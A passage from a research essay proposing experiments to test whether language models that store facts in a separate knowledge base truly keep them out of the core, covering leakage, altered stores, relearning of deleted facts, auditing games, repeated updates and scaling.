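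Li also describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years. Leading models were still memorizing obscure facts long after web search became a standard chatbot feature.

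Keeping this knowledge needn't take much computation, since Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicted its factual knowledge better than its active parameter count did. But such a large model doesn't fit in a phone's memory, so a small core with a separate store has a much clearer advantage on a phone than in a data centre.

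## What experiments would show whether separation works?

Guo and Chen argue that a separate knowledge base would make models easier to interpret, update and scale, but they don't describe a result that would prove them wrong. Later projects ran experiments, but mostly tested the benefit their own design was most likely to deliver. Researchers could run a stricter test by choosing in advance a rival to compare against and a result that would count against separation. They could take much of the method from two neighbouring fields. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of facts from trained models, can check whether a fact is gone or only hidden, and those who audit models for hidden faults have ways to compare their tools.

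Experiments need to test first whether the core still holds the facts, because easier interpretation, updating and scaling all depend on the facts being stored only outside it. If the core does hold them, it may give an old fact after the entry has been corrected, a lookup log may not show where an answer came from, and the core is larger than it needs to be.

### Does the core still know the facts?

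The simplest test is to switch off the store and ask the core factual questions. The raw score is hard to interpret, because a model can guess some answers. A better measure uses three accuracies:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{A_{\text{off}} - A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{guess}}}.$$

$A_{\text{off}}$ is the core's accuracy without its store, $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on the same text, and $A_{\text{guess}}$ is a model's accuracy on facts that were not in its training text. Leakage is 0 if the core's accuracy without its store equals $A_{\text{guess}}$ and 1 if it equals $A_{\text{ordinary}}$.

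The leakage estimate depends heavily on the guessing rate. The 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM trained on Wikipedia scored 27.4 on T-REx without its store, and its ordinary counterpart scored 46.3. Leakage is 54% if guessing scores 5, and 28% if guessing scores 20.

Ghosal and colleagues accounted for guessing by retraining their model without the target articles. The retrained model could still predict some facts that appeared only in those articles, so they counted these separately as "inferred" facts. Retraining a large model would take a lot of compute. An option that takes less is to invent 2,000 people with random birth years and mention half of them in the training text, some once and others hundreds of times. The core's accuracy on the people left out is then the guessing rate.

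The usual annotator should process the invented people along with everything else, so that it misses facts about them about as often as it misses real ones. If it misses 5% of mentions, a fact that appears 1,000 times still reaches the core 50 times without a lookup. Separation would fail this test if leakage approached 1 for frequently mentioned people.

The result also depends on how researchers switch off the store. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested the released 382-million-parameter LMLM on facts from its original database and from small databases of their own. When they deleted a fact and disabled retrieval, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests. Yet the 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 38.5 on T-REx without its database.

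One likely reason is that the model in Raeesi and Roed's tests still requested lookups and received "unknown" in reply. It has learned to copy whatever comes back, so it may have copied "unknown" even when it could have produced the answer. Feldman and colleagues instead blocked the lookup markers, which forced Co-LMLM to write plain text. T-REx may also contain more facts that a model can guess or that the annotator missed. Raeesi and Roed did not test an ordinary model on their questions, so the 0.11% doesn't measure how much less the LMLM remembers than an ordinary model.

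### Do its answers follow an altered store?

A core that relies on its store should change its answers when the store changes. Researchers could pick facts that an ordinary model of the same size knows well, replace half of them in the store with plausible falsehoods, and ask the core about all of them. The score would be the share of altered facts for which the core gives the new answer. Its answers about the unaltered facts would show whether the changes had disturbed anything else.

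Crespin and colleagues came closest to this with KARLA, which followed the altered facts more often than a RAG system did. A fuller version would add questions that use an altered fact as an intermediate step. If the store gives Mary Shelley's birth year as 1787, the model should also change its answer about how old she was when *Frankenstein* appeared. Separation would fail if the model kept giving the true answer for famous subjects, or if it followed the changes no better than an ordinary model with the same text in its prompt.

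To test a learned table like Engram's, researchers would have to freeze the core, train a second table on text with altered facts, and then swap the tables. If the answers about those facts don't change, either the core still holds the old facts or the new table failed to learn the altered ones. Testing the new table with a core that was never trained on the facts would help distinguish these explanations.

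### Can light training bring deleted facts back?

A model may stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) developed a test for this. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The questions included the years of major twentieth-century events, so knowing some answers was little help with the rest. If accuracy on the fifth group returned, the information must still have been in the weights.

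Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts that models had learned in their original training. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also uses retraining data that does not directly reveal the test answers.

Researchers could test whether the core still holds facts that have been deleted from the store. They would delete the facts, fine-tune the core on four-fifths of them as plain statements, and test it on the remaining fifth with lookups blocked. They would repeat the fine-tuning and testing with an ordinary model and with a core that had never seen the facts. Separation would have failed if the separated core recovered clearly more of the remaining facts than the core that had never seen them. This test would suit limited memory models particularly well, because a little training on other facts would teach the core to answer without lookups. It could therefore help to explain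 the gap between 0.11% and 38.5.

The facts to be deleted should come from the original training text. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, and guessing among four options could explain much of that. TOFU, the test about invented authors that both LMLM teams used, also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so it may make deletion look easier than it is.

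Retraining can also raise a model's score on questions about deleted facts without restoring any of those facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that unlearning had badly damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy on the target questions by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, because the training had partly repaired the whole model. Every relearning test therefore needs to measure general ability as well as recall of the deleted facts.

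Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that their method might miss facts if each one were hidden in a different part of the model's weights. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tries several kinds of attack, including retraining on facts that were never deleted and on part of the deleted set. A separated model would need to withstand both kinds of retraining.

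Ghosal and colleagues ran the strongest relearning test of a design built for deletion, because they compared it with a model that had never seen the deleted Harry Potter books. The two models relearned the text at nearly the same rate. They also performed alike when the researchers searched for unusual prompts that might extract the text. But the units assigned to the books are part of the model's own weights, so the result doesn't show how the core of an LMLM would behave.

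### Can auditors find the cause of an error faster?

Researchers often compare interpretability tools through auditing games, which Marks and colleagues used in 2025. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors with different tools try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models and an AI agent to audit them. The agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies, although tools that look inside the model sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent.

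A similar game could test whether separation makes errors easier to explain. Researchers would train a separated model and an ordinary one on the same text and plant matching faults in both.

| Fault | In the separated model | In the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Change Mary Shelley's birth year in the store | Change it with a weight-editing method |
| Missing fact | Delete the entry | Train without the fact |
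| Fact the model can't find | Alter the entry's search vector | Teach the fact in a single wording |
| Faulty inference | Train the core to subtract years and ignore months | Give it the same training |

Auditors would have an hour to identify the cause of each wrong answer, and would also propose a repair. A diagnosis would count only if the repair corrected the original answer and the answers to related questions without damaging other answers. Some cases should have no planted fault, to show how often auditors blame a component that isn't at fault.

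Auditors of the ordinary model should have the best tools, including the tracing method of Lindsey and colleagues. A second group should see only the questions and answers, and a third should audit an ordinary model with RAG, which also leaves a readable record of what it retrieved. *AuditBench* found that a behaviour is much easier to detect when planted in some ways than in others, so researchers should plant the faulty inference in several ways.

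Separation would fail this test if auditors found errors no faster overall in a separated model than in an ordinary one. Finding wrong facts much faster might not be enough if most errors are faulty inferences. Suppose auditors find a wrong fact in 2 minutes with a separated model and 30 with an ordinary one, but need 40 minutes to find a faulty inference in either. If a tenth of errors are wrong facts, the average time falls only from 39 minutes to 36. If nine-tenths are, it falls from 31 minutes to 6. The planted faults should therefore occur in roughly the same proportions as errors in ordinary use.

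Planted faults may also make tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. It tested explanations by using them to predict the effect of changing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 attempts.

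They then gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a change would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve the agent's predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier games where the behaviour had been planted. The agent could only read the activity, not change it, so the result doesn't apply to experiments like those of Lindsey and colleagues, who suppressed features and observed the effect.

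The same method would work for a separated model's natural errors. An auditor would read the lookup log and predict whether changing a certain entry would change the answer. Researchers would then change the entry and check. If auditors with the log predicted no better than those who saw only the conversation, the log would be readable but would explain little. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 on each complete investigation, so testing thousands of errors would be affordable.

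### Does the model survive ten thousand updates?

Published tests of updating mostly make one batch of changes and ask about the facts that changed. A more realistic test would make 10,000 changes in sequence and test the model after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them. The sequence should include additions, corrections and deletions, as well as several changes to the same subject, as when one prime minister replaces another. Each check would need four scores:

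- the changed fact, asked in several wordings;
- its consequences, such as the name of the new prime minister's wife;
- related facts that should stay the same, such as who held the office in January 2023;
- unrelated abilities, such as reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Making so many changes would help show whether small side effects add up. In the *Mixture-of-Memories* test, adding 200 entries spoiled one of 400 previously correct answers, or 0.25%. If the damage grew in proportion to the number of entries, adding 10,000 would spoil 12.5%. Nobody knows whether it would, and a test with 200 entries can't show it.

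The store should also contain the same fact in several forms. After Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry still listed Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States". The model retrieved that entry and gave the deleted answer. Deleting facts reduced accuracy on them from about 46% to 1% in LMLM's original database, but only from about 33% to 14% in databases with many such duplicates.

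The search settings may explain some of the surviving answers. When no entry was similar enough to the request, Raeesi and Roed's program returned the closest one anyway, whereas the original LMLM returned "unknown". A fair test should therefore include both settings and report how often each leads to a wrong answer when the entry for the question still exists.

Researchers should compare the separated model with RAG given the same new documents, the best sequential weight-editing method, and an ordinary model retrained periodically. They should record the computation used and the hours people spend finding duplicate entries. Separation would fail the test if accuracy fell steadily as updates accumulated, or if RAG handled the consequences of updates equally well with similar computation and labor. Replacing the core halfway through the experiment would also show how much of the store has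 to be rebuilt.

### Can the core and the store grow independently?

Guo and Chen hope to scale knowledge and reasoning separately. To test this, researchers would train cores of several sizes, combine each with stores of several sizes, and measure the loss for every combination. They would then check whether the benefit of a larger store depends on the size of the core. In this example, the losses are invented:

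| Core | Loss with small store | Loss with large store | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Large, if growth is independent | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Large, if growth is not independent | 1.80 | 1.78 | 0.02 |

If the large core reaches 1.70, the larger store helps it as much as it helps the small one, and developers could choose the two sizes separately. If it reaches only 1.78, the large core probably learned most of what the extra entries supply, and the store is mainly a substitute for a larger core. Statisticians call it an interaction when the store's benefit depends on the size of the core. In the second case, the interaction is the difference between the two reductions, $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$.

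Researchers have to choose the measurement scale in advance. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the independent case lowers it from 7.39 to 6.69 with the small core and from 6.05 to 5.47 with the large one. The two reductions are equal when measured in loss or as percentages of perplexity, but not in points of perplexity. Loss also varies randomly between training runs. If it typically varies by 0.005, an interaction calculated from four runs varies by about 0.01, so an interaction of 0.08 would be clear, but one of 0.01 could be chance.

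Existing results differ on whether larger cores benefit more from a separate memory. On Simple English Wikipedia, Feldman and colleagues' models had lower perplexity than ordinary models of the same size, at 11.8 versus 14.4 with 135 million parameters and 10.5 versus 14.0 with 360 million. Loss was therefore lower by about 0.20 and 0.29 respectively, so the larger core benefited more. In the *FactorEngram* experiments, a reproduction of Engram slightly helped a 340-million-parameter core but not one with 1 billion parameters. Neither comparison systematically varied the sizes of both the core and the memory.

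Cheng and colleagues tested a wide range of sizes for Engram's table, but with only one core. They also compared ways to divide a fixed budget between memory and experts at two model sizes. That comparison doesn't measure how memory size and core size interact, because a larger memory always meant fewer experts. Feldman and colleagues hope their work will lead to "knowledge scaling laws", which would require testing each memory size with each core size.

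The grid should measure abilities as well as loss. If knowledge and reasoning are really separate, scores on obscure facts should depend mainly on the store, and scores on hard problems with all the facts supplied should depend mainly on the core. Engram's large improvement on reasoning tests counts against this prediction, though it may still make Engram a better model. If factual scores kept rising as the core grew and the store stayed the same, the core would probably be memorising facts or getting better at finding them in the store. Repeating the store-off test for every core would help show which.

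Ghosal and colleagues ran a small version of that check. Raising the number of special units for each article from 50 to 250 greatly increased the model's recall of that article. Recall with those units switched off showed no consistent change. Storage could therefore grow without obvious leakage, at least in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a quarter of Wikipedia.

### Ruling out other explanations

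A separated model can do better than an ordinary one for reasons that have nothing to do with separation.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Equal training text | The model simply read more or better text |
| Equal computation, including annotation | The money would have achieved as much in longer training |
| Equal total parameters | The model had more room for facts |
| Equal storage in bytes | A large index was left out of the parameter count |
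| Equal help from stronger models | The annotator passed on its own abilities |
| An ordinary model with RAG | Access to documents was enough |
| Hard reasoning tests with all facts supplied | The tests were too easy or depended on recall |
| Repetition with much larger models | The benefit exists only at small scale |

No single baseline can satisfy all of these. An ordinary model as large as Co-LMLM's 58-gigabyte index would have about 29 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 80 times as many as Co-LMLM. If it used all of them for every token, it would also need far more computation. Researchers therefore need several baselines, each matched in a different way. Engram's comparison with an MoE model is unusually strict. The converted *Intern-S2-Mobius* has not yet been compared with a model given the same additional training.

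Help from stronger models is harder to control for. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues used annotations from GPT-4o and Gemini that contain judgements about what counts as a fact and how to ask for it. One control would train an ordinary model on the same questions and answers as extra text. Another would keep the lookups but also train the model on the returned values, to test whether memorising less helps.

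The reasoning tests also have to be difficult enough to show a difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks for distinguishing knowledge from reasoning are underexplored. Such benchmarks could be based on invented worlds, which are well suited to this provided that every model receives all the necessary facts. Researchers would also need cores with at least a few billion parameters.

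In the table below, "done" means that researchers ran most of the test with a suitable comparison, and "partly" means that they ran a smaller or easier version. "None known" means no known published result, though someone may have tried. The natively unlearnable model is the one by Ghosal and colleagues.

| Design | Store removed | Facts altered | Relearning | Timed audit | Many updates | Core and store sizes varied |
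|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Partly: no guessing rate | None known | None known | None known | Partly: deletions | Partly: four cores, one database |
| Co-LMLM | Partly: no guessing rate | None known | None known | None known | Partly: deletions | Partly: two cores, two stores on one of them |
| KARLA | None known | Done | None known | None known | Partly: one batch | None known |
| Engram | Partly: no guessing rate | None known | None known | None known | None known | Partly: many tables, one core |
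| Mobius | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| MeMo | None known | None known | None known | None known | Partly: two batches | Partly: two cores, one memory |
| Mixture-of-Memories | None known | Partly: exact questions only | None known | None known | Partly: 200 entries | None known |
| Natively unlearnable model | Done | None known | Done | None known | Partly: deletions | Partly: several stores, one core |
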